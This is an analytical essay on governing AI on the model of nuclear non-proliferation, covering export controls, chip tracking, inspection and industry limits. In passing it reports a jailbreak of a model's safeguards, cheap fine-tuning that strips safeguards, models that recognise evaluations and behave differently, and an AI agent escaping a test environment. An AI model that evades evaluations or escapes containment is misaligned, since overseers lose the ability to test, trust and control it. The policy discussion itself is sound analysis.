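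The researchers were right about the original wording, and the amendments fixed much of the problem. The entry has also had some use. In 2016 Italy withdrew the general export licence of Hacking Team, a spyware company in Milan, so the company needed approval for each sale outside Europe. But this kind of control works on identifiable companies that sell software, and it would not have stopped the Shadow Brokers.

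### Controls on AI models

In January 2025 the Biden administration put model weights on the American control list. The rule required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and 18 partner countries. It exempted open-weight models. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one, because controlling them would have achieved little. The rule could therefore protect only the lead that closed models had over open ones, and its coverage would shrink whenever a developer released a stronger open-weight model.

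In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the rule as rescinded, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says only that the administration adopted a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, the control on weights never took practical effect.

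A year later the same administration took a much more drastic step. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Ten days earlier, an executive order had invited developers to let the government examine certain advanced models for up to 30 days before release. That order expressly created no licensing requirement, according to HSF Kramer (2026).

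Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality at short notice. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said it understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said it had seen the technique find only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find.

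On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the directive for Mythos 5 only. It ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

The legal basis was doubtful. The department often uses letters telling a company that it needs a licence, including for chip exports to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. One of its two legal grounds concerned military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, yet the directive covered foreigners of every nationality. It was also unclear that remote use counted as an export, since users never receive the model's weights. Mayer Brown notes that three official opinions between 2009 and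 2014 had advised that using software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued.

The directive worked faster than any nuclear control could. One letter took two of the world's most capable models out of use, because a single American company held the weights and ran the models on computers it controlled. That central control makes a closed model easier to withdraw than plutonium. But Lawfare reported that the day after the letter, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that any business could download and run on its own machines. The Commerce Department had no comparable way to switch that model off.

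In August, officials told AI companies how the new testing would work. Only developers of closed American models with leading hacking abilities would submit them before release, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). Participation is voluntary, but executives thought it risky to refuse. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. By October the government had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell exactly which models it covered.

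### What has no counterpart

No near-universal treaty forbids states to acquire dangerous software. About 80 states belong to the Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime, which requires them to make it a crime to supply hacking tools for criminal use. The convention targets criminals and does not stop governments from writing exploits, which many do. No cut-off date like the NPT's 1967 one would separate a few recognised holders from everyone else, because dozens of governments and many private groups already have such tools.

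There is no suppliers' group for AI models. The Wassenaar Arrangement could in theory add model weights to its lists, but Russia is a member and could block the change. China, where several companies publish open-weight models, is not a member. Russia and China both belong to the NSG, which has its own rules on software.

The AI Security Institute does some of what an international inspectorate might do, but it belongs to one government. No treaty gives it the right to enter a company in another country, and it tests what models can do but does not track where copies of them are. IAEA inspectors can go to Japan or Brazil because those states have agreed to admit them and to keep accounts of their nuclear material for the inspectors to check.

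Controls on software are weaker partly because it is easy to copy, but also because governments value their own exploits, and companies and researchers use much of the same software for ordinary work. Leading AI models are more like nuclear technology than exploits are, because only a few companies can train them, but that similarity ends when a developer publishes the weights.

### Should governments restrict open-weight models?

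Open-weight models have been catching up with closed ones. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1 in January 2025 and claimed that it rivalled leading closed models at a fraction of the cost. Later that year, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) described the performance gap as closing rapidly.

If this continues, anyone will eventually be able to download a model with the hacking ability of GPT-6.2 Astra. They would still need powerful computers to run it, but a criminal group could rent or steal access to them.

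The first argument for restriction is that nobody can recall a released model. Özcan and colleagues warn of this, and also warn that users can bypass the model's safeguards. Users usually do this by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. Gomes cites an experiment that compromised a model's safeguards with ten examples for less than $0.20, and reports the AI Security Institute's finding that a few dozen examples can remove safeguards within minutes. A company that runs a closed model can notice an attack and ban the user, while the publisher of an open model may never find out.

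Gomes nevertheless opposes simple restrictions. The cheap experiment also worked on a closed model, because its owner let customers fine-tune it. Gomes mainly argues that restrictions would move risky use to places where nobody can monitor it. They would also hurt countries that cannot train their own models. Gomes cites a study that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, with AI chips available in 30 of them. For the other countries, a small downloadable model may be the only alternative to sending their data abroad.

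The fine-tuning point is weaker than it looks, because the owner of a closed model can screen customers' examples or stop offering fine-tuning. The displacement point is stronger. An article in Just Security argues that closing down American open-weight development would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models without slowing China. The release of GLM-5.2 is consistent with this, but it does not show that users switched because of American restrictions. Another Just Security article predicts that export controls on open models will leak, as the controls on PGP did.

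An American licensing system might also have to survive a court challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system from the start. The encryption cases show why this matters, although people cannot read weights the way they can read source code.

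There are options between banning open models and leaving them unregulated. A Tech Policy Press article argues against a ban but says developers should reduce foreseeable risks before release. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can help if governments apply them at the right points, but accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish it.

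A ban by one country would therefore probably achieve little while others keep publishing, but testing before release is easier to defend. It delays the developer a little, and it happens at the last point when anyone can hold a model back. The American exemption for open-weight models therefore seems backwards, because the government asks for tests of the models that companies can still switch off after release. The exemption does less harm while American open-weight models are less capable than closed ones, because officials get some warning from tests of closed models about what open ones will soon be able to do.

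That warning is useful only if defenders act on it. They could use the closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers have similar models, but somebody then has to install the repairs. Many computers still lacked the one repair that would have protected them from WannaCry when it struck, two months after that repair was released.

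## Could AI be governed on the nuclear model?

Since 2023, researchers, company heads and the UN Secretary-General have proposed governing AI through institutions modelled on nuclear ones. Hatz reviewed 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI governance. They cover governments' first reactions to the atomic bomb, rivalry between states, international agreements and safety rules for nuclear power stations. Critics usually object that AI is too different from nuclear technology, because it is software with many ordinary uses and private companies lead its development.

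Hatz argues that the comparison can teach something even where the two fields differ. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, doubts that an AI developer could protect a lead for long enough to leave its safety research until the last minute, because Soviet spies got secrets out of Los Alamos during the Manhattan Project. Nuclear history also makes radical ideas easier to discuss, because in 1946 governments seriously considered handing atomic energy to an international body.

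Hatz's argument is persuasive about learning lessons from nuclear history, although the choice of works favours its conclusion. Hatz included only works that engage with a nuclear case and recommend something for AI, which leaves out many writers who dismiss the comparison. Copying an institution also requires more than learning from its history, because the two fields have to be alike in whatever made the institution work.

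### An inspectorate for AI

In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote that the most powerful AI projects would probably need something like the IAEA, with the power to inspect systems and test them against safety standards. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, says the early calls for such an agency had little detail. Belfield proposes an agency that would set standards, monitor compliance and help more countries benefit from AI, combining promotion and control as the IAEA does. It would start with national testing institutes sharing their results, and inspectors would enter data centres only in the last of five phases.

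Belfield answers three criticisms of applying the nuclear model to AI. Some critics say that governments do not agree on the danger, and he replies that tests of new models will supply the evidence. Others say that software is intangible, and he points out that training a leading model takes enormous amounts of equipment and electricity. He also rejects the claim that the IAEA has failed, on the grounds that it built wide agreement on safeguards. The reply about equipment is the strongest, but it covers only training, since the finished model fits on a disk.

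Tests may not settle the dispute about danger either. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour, and that full access to the weights and training logs does not solve the problem. IAEA inspectors do not have this problem, because plutonium does not change when it is measured. An AI inspectorate could be fairly sure how many chips a data centre contained, but much less sure what its models could do.

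Officials disagree about the idea. A candidate for UN Secretary-General wanted rules for AI like those for nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). But the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told a Russian state news agency that he opposed global control of AI, according to RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026). Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) reports that Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy, thinks an AI equivalent of the IAEA is unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control.

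### Chips as the counterpart of fissile material

Most detailed proposals try to control AI through its chips. Hatz describes two early arguments for this approach. In 2023 Mauricio Baker studied how states had verified nuclear arms control and concluded that AI treaties might be no harder to verify, if they dealt with hardware and governments prepared the verification methods in advance. A year later Girish Sastry and colleagues argued that chips can be controlled in ways that data and algorithms cannot, because chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain.

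Belfield notes that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors. Controlling suppliers should therefore be easier for AI than it was for centrifuges.

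Sastry and colleagues accepted that the comparison with uranium has limits. Chips give off no radiation, so they are harder to detect, and a developer can release a model's weights without moving any hardware. A chip is also more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because training a model does not use up the chip. Counting a country's chips shows how much training it could do without showing which models it has trained.

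The table sets each nuclear function beside its nearest equivalent for AI.

| Nuclear function | Equivalent for AI | What carries over | What fails | Technical means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Owners report chips, data centres and large training runs | A few companies own most of the chips | Regulators rely on the companies' own figures | Cloud companies already keep most of the records |
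| Accounting | A registry follows each chip from the factory | Chips are separate items, like fuel assemblies | The count does not cover copies of weights | A registry is feasible soon, but meters inside chips need years of research |
| Inspection | Inspectors visit data centres and rerun part of the declared work | Visits, cameras and seals | Inspectors might see trade secrets, and models may behave differently under test | Visits are possible now, but proof of what a chip computed is not |
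| Supplier control | Governments license chips and chipmaking machines | The suppliers are even fewer | It works only while other countries cannot make equivalent chips | In use |
| Enforcement | Governments cut off chips or switch them off remotely | Sanctions and trade bans | Powerful states can still refuse, and few would accept a foreign off-switch | Trade bans exist, but secure off-switches need research |

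The mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least developed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Visiting a data centre needs no new technology. Checking a chip's location may need only software. A server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server.

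A secure meter that counts a chip's calculations does not yet exist, even as a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such devices, and another four years before enough chips contain them. A project that began today would therefore take five and a half to eight years. Some current chips have counters, but engineers designed them to find faults, and an owner could probably falsify their readings.

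Ansari proposes that the hardware meet the same standard as an IAEA seal. It does not have to be tamper-proof, but any interference should leave evidence. A government laboratory could alter a few chips, but altering thousands one by one would be impractical. A hidden flaw introduced at the factory would be more dangerous, because it could affect a whole production run.

Inspectors might also avoid relying on the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to collect evidence from the link between a data centre and the outside world. The method could help inspectors check a declared site, but it does not address undeclared ones.

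### What can outsiders see?

Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, so a data centre that draws 100 megawatts could hold about 100,000. Satellites can photograph the building and its cooling equipment, infrared cameras can detect its heat, and the electricity company knows how much power it uses.

The power draw also limits how much computing the site can do. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If the chips average 40 per cent of that during training, the total for a 30-day month is:

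100,000 chips × 4 × 10^14 operations per second × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 10^26 operations

That was the threshold in the American rule on model weights of January 2025. But an electricity meter cannot show whether the chips were training a new model, answering customers' questions or simulating the climate. Ansari reports that a program could recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from power use and other signals, but nobody has tested it systematically against an operator trying to evade detection.

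Smaller sites are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, because their large cooling plants look unusual. At 1 megawatt the cooling resembles that of ordinary buildings, and a 100-chip installation fits into a 12-metre container. The next table combines these findings with the time each site would take, on the same assumptions, to reach three proposed treaty limits.

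| H100 chips | Power | Visibility | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Difficult to hide | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Usually detectable, unless the owner hides it | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Hard to tell from other buildings | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No distinguishing feature | 290 days | 8 years | 790 years |

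A limit of 10^27 operations would be fairly easy to enforce by spotting buildings from outside, because a site small enough to go unnoticed would need many years to exceed it. A limit of 10^24 would be nearly impossible to enforce this way, since a building with 1,000 chips could exceed it in a month. The proposal with that limit therefore also requires monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, and its success would depend on tracing the chips.

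Public records cannot yet account for every advanced AI chip. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten, who cite this count, think investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is about 5 per cent of the total, enough to fill a hundred 10-megawatt sites if the chips were as powerful as H100s. Chipmakers and intelligence agencies presumably know more than the public records show.

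A state might also hide a larger site deliberately. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines one way to hide a site and notes that nobody had seriously investigated how detectable underwater data centres would be. Yet the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared focus more on monitoring known data centres than on finding hidden ones. IAEA inspectors had the same priorities until they discovered Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme.

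### The chip controls that already exist

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The controls also cover chipmaking equipment, and ASML is not allowed to sell its most advanced machines to China. Belfield proposes to build on these rules, but unlike the Nuclear Suppliers Group's, they serve one country's strategy towards a rival, and that country can change them when its interests change. In December 2025 President Donald Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a previously restricted chip, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue.

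Smugglers evade the controls by re-exporting chips through third countries, as the Khan network did with centrifuge parts. Ansari points out that the rules assume somebody can check where a chip goes after its sale, but provide no way to do it. In 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

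In 2024 Belfield cited assessments that such diversion was small. It is still small as a share of the world's chips, since 140,000 is less than 1 per cent of 20.2 million. But 140,000 chips comparable to the H100 would fill fourteen 10-megawatt data centres. The controls can therefore slow a national AI industry but still fail to stop an individual forbidden project.

It is also unclear how long there will be so few suppliers. Ansari cites one study that finds Chinese chipmaking generations behind in key areas and another that finds some Chinese chips close to matching recent Western designs. A third, using game theory, finds that very strict controls can backfire by pushing a rival to develop its own industry. Kemp raised similar doubts about export controls on centrifuges.

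### Access in exchange for restraint

Several proposals copy the NPT's bargain. "Chips for Peace", which Cullen O'Keefe published in 2024, takes its name from Eisenhower's speech. Member states would regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits widely and deny essential inputs such as chips to countries that stay out. According to Hatz, "NPT+", which Emery-Xu and colleagues proposed the same year, would let advanced AI spread to a limited number of states under agreed rules on its use. The most specific proposal, Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement", would let a country import the best chips only if an international agency had certified its AI regulation.

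Access to chips could be a stronger incentive to join an AI agreement than access to reactors was to join the NPT. Early suppliers sold reactors to states outside the NPT, so joining brought little additional access. A chip agreement could exclude outsiders from the start, and members would have a reason to keep complying because they would need new chips as their old ones became outdated. But the agency could not impose this exclusion itself because, as Gomes notes, export controls belong to states. The scheme would work only if the supplier countries acted together.

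The offer is least attractive to China, the country whose participation matters most. China already makes AI chips, and an agreement that made it depend on American approval would repeat the main fault of the Baruch Plan. Hatz reports the argument that a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers share a view of what stability in AI would mean and see a benefit in joint restraint. Until then, such a bargain could probably bind only smaller states, which do not train the most powerful models.

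### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to restrain the great powers without a treaty. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", each state would expect its rivals to sabotage any attempt it made to dominate the world through superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The sabotage could range from cyberattacks to bombing data centres.

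The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas this scheme threatens an attack to stop a project before it succeeds. Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor is a closer precedent, and Iraq responded by starting a secret enrichment programme. A government that expected sabotage would have a similar reason to hide its computers or spread them out. Hatz also describes an opposing idea, that states could protect their AI infrastructure by threatening to retaliate against anyone who attacks it. If those threats were credible, the threat of sabotage would be much less credible.

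Sabotage would also make states less willing to accept inspection. Seven of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry of chip locations. A state that feared attacks on its data centres could refuse to reveal where they were, as Iran has with its enriched uranium. Governments therefore probably cannot rely on both inspection and the threat of sabotage.

### The main objections

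Chip controls do not stop anyone from copying a model's weights. Supporters reply that the controls act earlier, by preventing the training of a dangerous model, and that running a large model for many users also takes many chips. This is a good reply for a model that nobody has trained yet, but a poor one for a model that somebody has already stolen or published, because a small group needs far fewer chips to run a model than its developer needed to train it.

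Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the amount needed halved every year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take 10,000 in a little over three years and 1,000 in less than seven. By then the project would be too small for satellites to recognise. Ansari adds that developers have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, though it is unclear whether this method can scale to the largest models.

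Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) reply in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that an expert panel could lower the limit whenever a smaller training run matched an earlier model's performance. This would keep the rule up to date but not make it enforceable, because each reduction would bring more and smaller sites under it. A significant quantity of plutonium does not shrink every year, and of all the differences between the two cases, this is the most serious problem for a treaty based on chips.

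The objection that companies lead in AI is weaker. Companies also build reactors and run enrichment plants, and the IAEA deals with them through their governments. In June 2026, a single letter from the US Commerce Department made Anthropic switch off two of its best models. Companies make an agreement harder to reach when they lobby against it, but they cannot keep inspectors out if their government has agreed to admit inspectors.

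Disagreement about the risk is a more serious problem. Governments had seen what a nuclear weapon did to Hiroshima, yet they took more than two decades to agree on the NPT. Evidence of AI's hacking ability is accumulating quickly, but whether people could lose control of AI is still disputed, and tests are less reliable if models can recognise them.

Time is the other difficulty. The IAEA began work 12 years after the first nuclear explosion, and the NPT took effect 13 years after that. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General asked countries in November 2026 to set up AI safeguards within a year. Belfield accepts that the institutions he proposes could take years or decades but argues that governments can build them in steps. They could start with reporting rules, a chip registry and visits to data centres,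 which do not require new hardware. These measures would be useful against careless companies but much less useful against a government determined to cheat.

### The companies' proposal for agreed limits

A deal among AI companies could come sooner than a treaty. Altman and Brockman proposed one on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and could pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment, and that this had "a real competitive cost". It wants common rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind, which is much the same demand that France made of the other nuclear exporters in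 the 1970s.

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of about ten, and a lower score is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's scores a few days earlier. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a member of the evaluation group METR who prefers perplexity to a limit on computing, because much recent progress comes from using computing more efficiently. A perplexity limit would not need lowering each time efficiency improved.

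Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's figures on essentially the same measure and offered to work on shared measures, but criticised perplexity as the basis for a limit. Perplexity is measured after the first stage of training, when the model has learned only to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems, so perplexity misses much of what makes it capable. Kaplan also considers perplexity easy to game, and expects a limit would push companies to do more reinforcement learning.

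Evidence from open-weight models supports the first of these criticisms. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found that among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about 52 per cent as fast as for the best open-weight models overall. If the same is true of closed models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The effect would be smaller if companies shifted their efforts to the second stage, as Kaplan expects.

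A better measure would not be enough to make the limits work. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also lacks inspectors and penalties, but its members can often see when a competitor builds a reactor abroad. An AI company can train a model past an agreed limit without its competitors knowing, unless it lets somebody else test the model before release.
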